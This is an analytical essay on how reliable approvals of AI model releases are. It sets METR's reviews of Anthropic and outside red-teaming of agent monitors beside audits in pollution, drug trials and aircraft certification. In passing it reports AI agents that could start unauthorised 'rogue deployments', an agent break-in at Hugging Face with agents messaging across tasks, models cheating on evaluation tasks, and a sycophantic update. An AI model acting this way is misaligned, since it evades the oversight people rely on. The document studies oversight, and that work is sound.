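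An approver can reach the right conclusion by an unreliable method. A doctor who reads the wrong patient's chart, for example, may still be correct in declaring someone healthy. If the survey would have produced much the same result for a somewhat more capable model, its likelihood ratio was close to 1, and Anthropic's finding deserved little weight as evidence even though it was true.

This review is also the best evidence that METR's agreement is informative. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but also published a finding that the company's main evidence was inadequate, which a reviewer trying to please the developer could have left out. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing.

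### Is Anthropic's research moving twice as fast?

METR's point about acceleration soon became the main question. In its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI was significantly speeding up its research but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It still rated the risk from automated research as low. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company sounded less sure than in February because its best task-based tests no longer challenged the models.

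METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. It asked whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic during the model's development, and whether using the model would do so now. METR had access for ten business days and tested the model on five tasks. The evaluation was preliminary, and Anthropic could edit the summary that appeared in its system card.

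A much deeper study followed on 5 November. For about 11 weeks from mid-August, METR examined internal data and interviewed around 15 key staff. thezvi quotes the main results at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

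METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of it by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Based on all the evidence, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

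The August report and the November study seem to contradict each other because they measured different things. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast it would go without AI. METR's central estimate, 1.9, is the ratio of recent growth in scores to earlier growth, whatever the cause. If AI accounts for just over half of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.45. If it accounts for the whole increase, the factor is 1.9. Both are below 2, so METR's estimate is compatible with a company saying that AI has not yet doubled the speed of its research.

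The two comparisons can also differ in the other direction. If useful discoveries become harder to find each year, researchers have to work faster to keep scores growing at the old rate. AI could then have more than doubled the speed of research while the growth rate of scores rose by less.

The dates and models differ as well. The August report stopped at mid-July, when Anthropic's most capable model was an unreleased one that METR calls Model 2. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's figures run to October and include two newer unreleased models, which finished training between August and October. Anthropic had published an estimated speed-up of about 1.7 in a system card for one of its smaller Haiku models, and adding the recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. The Opus 5.5 system card had put the speed-up at 1.5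 or more, as thezvi also notes. Successive estimates rose, but they do not contradict one another.

Several other figures for the effect of AI on research sound similar and mean something else.

| What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times |
| How much faster the models are improving, in METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
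| One researcher's output, with help from coding agents | More than 2 times |
| Staff's own estimates of their productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times |

The third estimate comes from a July note by METR (2026) on a rise in how much code Anthropic's researchers produce. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI and now produce eight times as much code of the same quality, then under a standard economic model their total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because the other half of their work has not sped up.

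The last estimate, from informal Slack polls and interviews, is probably the least reliable. If staff really were 12 times as productive but progress only doubled, most of their extra output did not speed up improvements to the models. Staff may also have overestimated their productivity. When METR (2026) ran its own survey of AI use in May, respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work. METR gave reasons to doubt that even these gains were so large.

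METR and Anthropic still disagreed on some points. METR found that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI alone having doubled the pace of progress, a stronger claim than Anthropic had made in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, went further. Based on METR's study and her reading of Anthropic's policy, it looked to her as though research had already passed the point of "dramatic acceleration".

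METR and Anthropic agreed about the risk but may have disagreed about the threshold. The threshold also matters because some of Anthropic's duties, including its remaining promises to delay, begin only when a model crosses one. A company could be right that its models are not yet dangerous and still be slow to notice that its own rules now require it to do more.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a public reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He did not say whether the models had crossed the threshold, but he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood in relation to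 its policy.

### When the evidence is secret

Outsiders have few ways to check METR's November findings. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted evidence could help other developers move faster.

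McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder to check METR's work. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and give others a "roadmap", which would worsen the risks that METR is worried about. The argument is reasonable, but also convenient for a company with competitors. An outsider who hasn't seen the redacted passages can't tell how much the redactions are motivated by safety rather than commercial interest.

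METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on it. This protects readers, who at least know what they are missing. In the 2025 review, the redactions were small, and METR could point to the few that mattered to its assessment. By November 2026, however, the public had a conclusion from a respected evaluator but only a small part of the reasons for it. METR acknowledges in its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

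The study therefore has some of the weaknesses of a sign-off. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that METR's own staff did not entirely agree. Another evaluator with the same data might have reached 1.5 or 2.5.

Still, there are reasons to give the conclusion considerable weight. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they give it free access to models. According to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for the finding. Anthropic's interests are harder to interpret. A finding that its research is speeding up could alarm regulators, but it could also impress investors, and the company was about to sell shares to the public.

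### When the outsider chooses the question

When METR reviews a risk report, it starts from the developer's argument and looks for flaws in it. This is efficient, but the developer still decides which dangers to discuss and what counts as a low risk. An outside evaluator who chooses the question and builds their own case can form a different impression of the same models.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a trial of this approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR assessed the AI agents they were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR wanted to know how likely these agents were to start a "rogue deployment", in which AI systems run inside a company without its knowledge or permission.

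METR's answer was mixed. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), an automated summary, METR's main finding was that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them robust enough to survive a serious effort to remove them. METR left out indirect ways in which AI might weaken human control. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

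In the same period, METR agreed with Anthropic that sabotage by Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought that current agents could plausibly begin to operate without permission. The two findings are consistent, because a small rogue deployment that staff can find and stop need not lead to a catastrophe. But a hospital manager who heard only that an independent evaluator considered the risk of catastrophe "very low" might be surprised by the other finding.

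Outsiders can also test a safeguard by attacking it. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get around some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. These exercises show that one or two outsiders, given a few weeks and good access, can find weaknesses that a developer's staff had missed or had not fixed, but they don't show that either company's conclusions about risk were wrong.

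### How much can a few agreements show?

METR agreed with Anthropic in all four reviews, but four reviews are too few to show much about Anthropic's judgement. Even if the reviews were independent trials, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with METR disagreeing in up to about 53% of similar cases. They were not independent, because METR reviewed Anthropic each time and two of the reviews concerned the same model.

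A bigger problem than the number of reviews is that, as far as anyone can tell, all of these models really did pose a low risk of catastrophe. METR's agreement therefore shows that it does not raise false alarms, but not how often it would notice a dangerous model that Anthropic had wrongly approved. The May review is some evidence that METR could notice one, because it identified an argument that could have failed for a more capable model and said that it would probably have rejected the conclusion without other evidence.

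Anthropic may also be an unusually favourable example. It volunteered for these reviews and gave METR more information than METR had seen in any earlier evaluation. A developer with a weaker argument for safety has more reason to refuse such a review. The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic is therefore little evidence that developers' approvals are sound in general, particularly at companies that have never let an outside reviewer examine their reasoning.

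An outside reviewer's agreement covers only what the reviewer examined. METR's May review dealt with automated research and did not cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons in the same Risk Report. In August, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, as rud.is describes. Someone who had heard in May that an independent evaluator agreed with "the risk report" could have been reassured about a danger the evaluator had not assessed.

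Future reviews will probably depend even more on judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models' AI research abilities are also getting harder to measure. In 2025, METR could rely on the fact that Opus 4 was not capable enough to do serious harm. Once models are capable enough, outside reviewers will have to depend on evidence about a model's goals and the safeguards around it, the parts of Anthropic's case that METR has criticised most often.

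## What do other industries show about internal and paid approval?

METR's reviews of one AI developer are too few to show how often approvers pass something unsafe because of who employs or pays them. Other industries have relied on internal and paid approval for much longer, and researchers and official inquiries have sometimes checked the approvals against the facts. Evidence from pollution audits, drug trials and aircraft suggests that approvers often favour whoever pays them. It also shows that a formally independent reviewer can approve something without examining it properly.

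### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

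Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator approved the changes and was part of the study team. The researchers moved a random half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee high enough to cover the cost of the work. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

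The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of these plants.

Under the usual arrangement, the audits were very misleading. Auditors reported that 93% of plants kept particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, within the legal limit, and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% of plants over the limit. Many auditors probably skipped some measurements, because plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant.

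The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. The engineers measured the true pollution levels separately, so their results also let us estimate a likelihood ratio. Under the usual arrangement, 55.7% of readings were truly within the limit, but auditors reported 84.5% as within it. Even if auditors passed every reading that was within the limit, they must also have passed at least 28.8 of the 44.3 readings in every hundred that were over it, or 65% of them. The likelihood ratio of a pass was therefore at most 1/0.65, or about 1.5.

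| | Plant chooses and pays | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within it | 85% | 67% |
| Violations that auditors passed | At least 65% | At least 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | At most 1.5 | At most 7 |
| Chance that a passed reading was truly within the limit | At most 66% | At most 92% |

These ratios are close to the 1.4 and 9 of the invented lenient and strict approvers above. In the earlier comparison of insiders with outsiders, the insider lost his advantage once he knowingly passed more than about 18% of unsafe models. Gujarat's auditors passed a far larger share of violations than that, although auditors who never took the measurements can't have known which plants were over the limit.

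Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they were less likely to report compliance at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come only from more honest firms joining the trial. The same auditor's approval was more or less reliable depending on the terms of the job, so the regulator could not have used a firm's good general reputation to decide which reports to believe.

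The plants responded to more accurate audits by polluting less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their pollution. But the evidence for this result is weaker than the evidence for the one about honesty. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The fall in average pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

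The trial is the cleanest evidence available that auditors' incentives change what they report. It doesn't show how much of the change came from who paid, because the researchers changed several things at once. They think these changes depended on each other, because central payment would do little if plants could still pick a lenient auditor, and a plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the readings. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Paying AI evaluators from a common fund, as some people propose, might therefore achieve much less than the trial did without the other changes.

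### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Bias can be harder to find in medical research than in Gujarat's audits. An auditor there could write down a false number, but a company can run a technically sound trial and still make a favourable result more likely. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, examined this in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), which combined 75 papers comparing studies sponsored by drug and medical device makers with studies funded in other ways. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, and earlier reviews had reached similar results.

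Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). If 50 of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, we would expect about 64 of 100 sponsored ones to do so. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers compared findings about harms, and they were inconclusive.

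The conclusions also matched the results less often in sponsored studies, so some of the bias seems to enter in the write-up. Readers can avoid that part of the bias by looking at the data instead of the summary. Similarly, if a system card gives scores and describes them as reassuring, readers can judge the scores for themselves.

Bias in the results themselves is harder to avoid, because the usual checks don't detect it. Reviewers judge a trial's quality partly by whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, kept track of them afterwards and reported all the planned outcomes. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on these points and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. Cochrane concluded that the difference in results came from biases that these checks don't capture.

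Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) gives the reviewers' list of other ways sponsors can influence a study, including how researchers frame the question, design the study and analyse the data. One important choice is what to compare the drug with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, in which most of the industry-funded trials gave the control group a placebo, another drug from the same company or the same drug at a different dose. Even if such a trial is perfectly randomised and blinded, it can't show that a competitor's drug works better.

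This is similar to Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who reports everything truthfully but chooses what to investigate. An AI developer could run a well-documented red-team exercise with plenty of time and testers, but have the testers imitate only unskilled attackers. A reader who checked the work's quality would find little wrong with it. Sponsors can also influence which dangers researchers study. The same article describes a survey of research projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% looked at lack of exercise and only 10% at highly processed food.

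Unlike in Gujarat, nobody assigned the funding at random. Companies may pay for trials of the drugs they think most likely to work, and some of the difference could then reflect better drugs. Suppose, with invented figures, that independent studies favour 90% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't, and that half of all drugs work. They would favour 55% of drugs overall. If sponsored studies favoured 74%, which is about 34% more, there could be two very different reasons:

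- The sponsored studies are biased and favour 98% of the drugs that work and 50% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio of a favourable study then falls from 4.5 to about 2.
- The sponsored studies are as accurate as the others, but 77% of the sponsors' drugs work. The ratio is still 4.5.

Cochrane attributes the difference to bias, and the mismatch between results and conclusions supports that. But its comparison can't show how much of the difference is bias, because nobody had a separate measurement of which drugs worked.

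### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Aviation is a closer parallel to an AI developer's own sign-off. Good Morning America notes that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some aircraft certification to manufacturers under a programme that Congress mandated. The FAA authorises certain Boeing employees to check on its behalf whether designs meet its requirements, and they remain on Boeing's staff while they do this.

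In March 2017, the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor gave false readings of the plane's angle to the oncoming air, and new software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two such sensors. Most pilots did not know the software existed.

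During an 18-month investigation, staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey of the employees who acted for the FAA (*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). Of those who responded, 39% had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how many of them gave in to the pressure.

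In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

In 2013, one of these employees agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to Boeing's minutes, calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In 2015, one asked whether the software was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. In 2016, one raised concerns about false sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation, the main causes of both crashes. Colleagues did not deal with the concerns properly, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA.

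Some Boeing employees therefore had the expertise that is supposed to justify delegation, and they noticed the danger years before the crashes, but their knowledge didn't reach the FAA. Not every failure to report broke a rule. For example, Boeing had no duty to tell the FAA about the simulator test.

The FAA also approved a change to the pilots' manual based on outdated information. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Either way, the approval was weak evidence of safety, because the officials were judging a version of the software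 that Boeing had already replaced.

These findings need some caution because staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and they investigated this aircraft because it had crashed. An investigation of a successful aircraft might also find ignored warnings. However, much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own records, and neither political bias nor hindsight would explain the results of a 2016 survey. If the certification complied with the regulations, as Boeing and the FAA have both suggested, then compliance was a poor guide to safety.

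The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf. The law also forbids supervisors to interfere with these employees' work, but it kept the system of delegation. In 2024, an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing's reforms had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

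### The Nimrod's independent adviser

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an official inquiry and published its report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009. Much of it concerns the aircraft's safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared between 2001 and 2005.

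The risk of such a fire came from design changes made decades earlier, and Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified it and prevented the accident. But the people preparing the case assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left around 40% of the hazards unresolved, yet gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the job.

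The ministry also had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ did not read BAE Systems' reports or otherwise check its work, sent a poorly briefed employee to a crucial meeting, and then supported the sign-off. QinetiQ worked for the ministry, not BAE Systems, so it didn't have the conflict of interest that corrupted the Gujarat audits. More likely, everyone involved shared the same assumption and wanted to complete the project.

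The paperwork showed that a manufacturer, an adviser and a ministry all agreed, but the agreement of QinetiQ, the adviser, added almost nothing, as with the reviewer who always copies the first reviewer's verdict. Haddon-Cave worked with the benefit of hindsight, but an adviser who endorses reports without reading them is at fault whether or not an accident follows. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to encourage the people who write them to look for dangers instead of arguing that a system is safe.

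### How far do these comparisons apply to AI?

The Gujarat auditors measured known quantities, such as the concentration of dust in smoke, against a fixed legal limit. A second team could repeat a measurement to check whether the first was right. AI evaluators have no settled way to measure most of the dangers they look for. Even an unbiased evaluator can get very different answers, as METR did when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

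Removing bias would therefore help less in AI than in Gujarat. Suppose the lenient approver, who passes 98% of safe models and 70% of unsafe ones, misses the danger in 30% of unsafe models and knowingly passes another 40% to please the developer. Removing all the bias would raise the likelihood ratio of an approval from 1.4 to about 3.3. That is still far below the strict approver's 9, and only better tests could close the rest of the gap.

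The lack of settled measures could also make bias worse. A dishonest auditor in Gujarat had to invent a number that a re-check might expose, whereas an AI evaluator who wants to please a developer can make a series of favourable judgement calls that are each defensible. A second team could still re-check some of the work, for example by rerunning an automated test on the same version of a model or confirming that a reported jailbreak still works. It would be much harder to re-check a judgement that a model's risk of causing a catastrophe is low, and harder still to pay evaluators according to how accurate such judgements were.

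Random assignment would also be harder for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and hundreds of broadly similar plants, whereas few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models. An audit visit in Gujarat took about a day, but METR needed about two months to review Anthropic's first sabotage report. Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may be better where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about the client. They also note that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with few firms, though they think recent American history shows this isn't enough without oversight.

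The 737 MAX and the Nimrod are famous because they failed, so these aircraft cases show how approval can go wrong but not how often it does. The trial and the drug review are better evidence of how common bias is, because they also include the approvals and studies that turned out well.

### Why regulators still rely on insiders

Delegation has survived these failures partly because manufacturers know things that regulators don't. An engineer who has spent years on an aircraft's flight controls will usually understand them better than a visiting inspector. Regulators would also need many more people to do the work themselves. In March 2019, the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told the Senate that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Flying also became much safer in the two decades before the 737 MAX crashes, while the FAA was delegating much of its work.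 This suggests that employees' approvals have some value, though it doesn't prove that delegation is safe, since better engines, training and air traffic control also helped.

The argument is at least as strong in AI, where much of the relevant expertise is inside a few companies and the systems change every few months. However, insiders' expertise is a better reason to have them test the system and report what they find than to let them make the final decision. On the 737 MAX, the FAA could have benefited more from hearing its Boeing representatives' doubts about MCAS than from their approvals. It could have required them to report such doubts directly and kept the decision for itself, although it would still have needed enough experts of its own to understand their reports.

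## What would make an internal approval worth more?

At AI developers, insiders make the final decision to release a model. Their approval is stronger evidence of safety if the assessors miss fewer dangers and the company's leaders approve fewer models that they know or suspect are unsafe. Better tests help assessors notice dangers, but how the company organises the decision also matters a lot, including how much time assessors have and what happens to employees who object.

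A layperson can often check such arrangements more easily than test results. For example, finding out who sets the biologists' pay doesn't require an understanding of biology.

### Assessors who don't work for the product's managers

If the manager who wants to launch a model also decides the assessors' pay and promotion, the assessors have a reason to resolve doubtful cases in favour of release. Having them report to someone else reduces this bias, although it may make them less familiar with the product. An outsider can check this by asking who appoints the assessors, who reviews their work and who can move them to another job.

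OpenAI meets this condition only partly, because the leadership that decides on releases also appoints the Safety Advisory Group. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the group's leaders serve one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI says this combines continuity with fresh perspectives, but because the terms are short, a chair who opposes a launch may soon be working for the people who wanted it.

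Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer takes part in deciding what to release, and as a co-founder he presumably holds a large stake in the company.

### The power to stop a release

Independent assessors make little difference if the company can ignore them. Giving them a veto prevents leaders from knowingly releasing a model that failed its review. But an assessor who can block a launch may be more reluctant to object than one who only gives advice.

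A written policy can show who holds a veto, but to find out whether the company honours it, an outsider would need to see cases in which an assessor said no and what the company did next. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto, so it could not have stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra by itself if the chief executive had wanted to go ahead. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found it unclear from developers' policies who has the final say or a veto.

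### Criteria set before the results

METR reported three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. A developer that chose its scoring method after seeing the results could pick the figure that kept its model below a threshold, and might sincerely believe that figure was the best one.

Setting the criteria first reduces this error. The developer could publish its thresholds and scoring rules before testing, or give a dated copy to an outsider if they are confidential. A written plan could also have prevented Anthropic from following up only the worrying answers in its survey of 16 employees. Assessors should still be able to change the plan if a test turns out to be broken, but they should record the change and its effect on the verdict.

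OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold, though its final finding is a "holistic judgment". Developers are vaguer about how much risk they would accept. All twelve companies that SaferAI assessed scored below 25% on this, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions.

### Enough time

More time mainly helps assessors find faults they would otherwise miss. How much time they had is also easy to verify if the developer publishes the date they received the final version and the date of the decision.

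In August 2026, OpenAI gave itself more time to gather evidence of alignment by putting its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. But the decision covered only one run, and a company under more competitive pressure might not repeat it.

Time spent on a safety review after release doesn't help whoever has to approve the release. Anthropic put thoroughness ahead of speed in its 2025 sabotage report, which came out months after the public began using Claude Opus 4.

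### Written dissent that reaches the board

People who decide on a release often don't know what their colleagues know. Boeing employees noticed dangers in the 737 MAX that the FAA never heard about, and some of OpenAI's testers had misgivings about its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Less of this knowledge gets lost if employees can send the board written objections that managers can't edit. The board could report each year how many objections it received and how many were about models the company then released. An outside reviewer could interview staff and compare their accounts with the board's papers.

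OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can demand information, but its members have to know what to ask for. Anthropic offers the best public example of written dissent, although it concerned a risk report and not a decision to release a model. In 2025, its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, a group of employees who look for weaknesses in the company's alignment work, reviewed the sabotage report that METR also examined. Anthropic published both reviews alongside the report.

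The team saw evidence that the report left out, and the authors revised their draft several times in response to comments from the team and METR. In its review, the team agreed that the risk was very low, but it questioned some of the report's arguments and evidence and suggested improvements for later reports. The authors did not accept every criticism, but they thought that more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements. As a result of the exercise, Anthropic also revised its account of how sabotage could happen and changed its training so that models' written reasoning would be more faithful and easier to monitor.

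An employee reviewer can check a report against the internal evidence and ask the engineer who ran a test what went wrong. But an employee may not know what other teams have done, as the sabotage report's mistake about the model's training showed.

An employee also can't show outsiders that the company would have published a harsher review. The team's criticisms are more informative than its agreement because Anthropic had a reason to leave them out. The team's agreement would be more credible if Anthropic promised to publish the next review whatever the team concludes.

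### A published record of refusals and reversals

Publishing refusals to approve a system helps outsiders estimate how strict the approver is, though it doesn't prevent any particular mistake. An independent reviewer would need to check the published record against the company's internal log, because a developer could publish only the refusals that make it look careful.

In 2026, OpenAI announced several pauses and its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. These examples don't show how often it refuses approval. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the GPT-6.1 decision as part of the normal course of business. If so, there may be other refusals that OpenAI has not made public.

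### What would an internal auditor check?

Someone inside the company could check whether it meets these conditions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this job to internal auditors, who examine how an organisation manages its risks and report directly to the board. Internal auditors are already common in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies.

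| Level | What the auditors would check | How quickly their findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect real behaviour, and whether filters withstand attacks | Quickly | High |
| The systems around it | Access controls, monitoring and responses to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions and who can override them | Slowest | Low |

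An internal audit would mostly judge the process that leads to an approval. Gomez and colleagues don't rule out auditing the model itself, which they think gives the most direct evidence of danger. But auditing a model requires scarce specialists, and the findings go out of date as people discover new jailbreaks. Many developers also already have outsiders test their models, while few outsiders examine how developers handle the results.

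OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face illustrates why the process matters. An audit of how staff handled alerts might have revealed that the leaders who restarted the cybersecurity evaluations lacked information their colleagues had, which a test of the model would not have shown. But if auditors found only that a company faithfully follows a weak procedure, their approval would mean little more than that the company ran its tests.

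A developer could employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining them, with a chief audit executive on the company's staff bringing in outside specialists. Employees could then handle the most sensitive information while the outsiders add some independence. Auditors with access to logs and code can do better work than those who see only policies and organisation charts, but wider access raises the risk of leaks. The developer could reduce that risk by limiting how long auditors have access or by having them work in a secure room.

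Auditors could report once a year, every three to six months, after particular events or continuously. Developers release major models about every 110 days, so a yearly audit might come after three models had already been approved. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest checking some subjects more often than others. They also cite Jonas Schuett, an early advocate of internal audit for AI, who warns that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

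### Should training require a safety case?

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed writing down the argument for an approval before a model is finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI treats that as a long-term goal because each new level of ability makes models harder to understand and makes it harder to write a case as rigorous as those in aviation.

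IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes an OpenAI proposal under which several senior managers would review a training run's safety case, and each could veto the run. They would include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. A run would also pause automatically if staff didn't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next.

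These vetoes go further than the Safety Advisory Group's power to make recommendations. They could also stop a model earlier, which matters because models have caused harm before release. But the extra vetoes add little if their holders make the same mistake, as a head of research and a chief scientist might if both want the run to continue.

Unlike a bare sign-off, a safety case shows outsiders which argument the approver relied on. The argument may be that the model can't cause a given harm, that the safeguards would stop it, or that the model wouldn't try.

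Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case for the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It might have claimed that:

- the models could not reach the internet;
- agents working on separate tasks could not communicate;
- monitors would alert staff to an escape in time;
- staff would then stop the tests.

The internal team that had seen the agents' messages could have pointed out that the second claim was false. This example relies on hindsight, though, and people may not think to write down an assumption that seems obvious.

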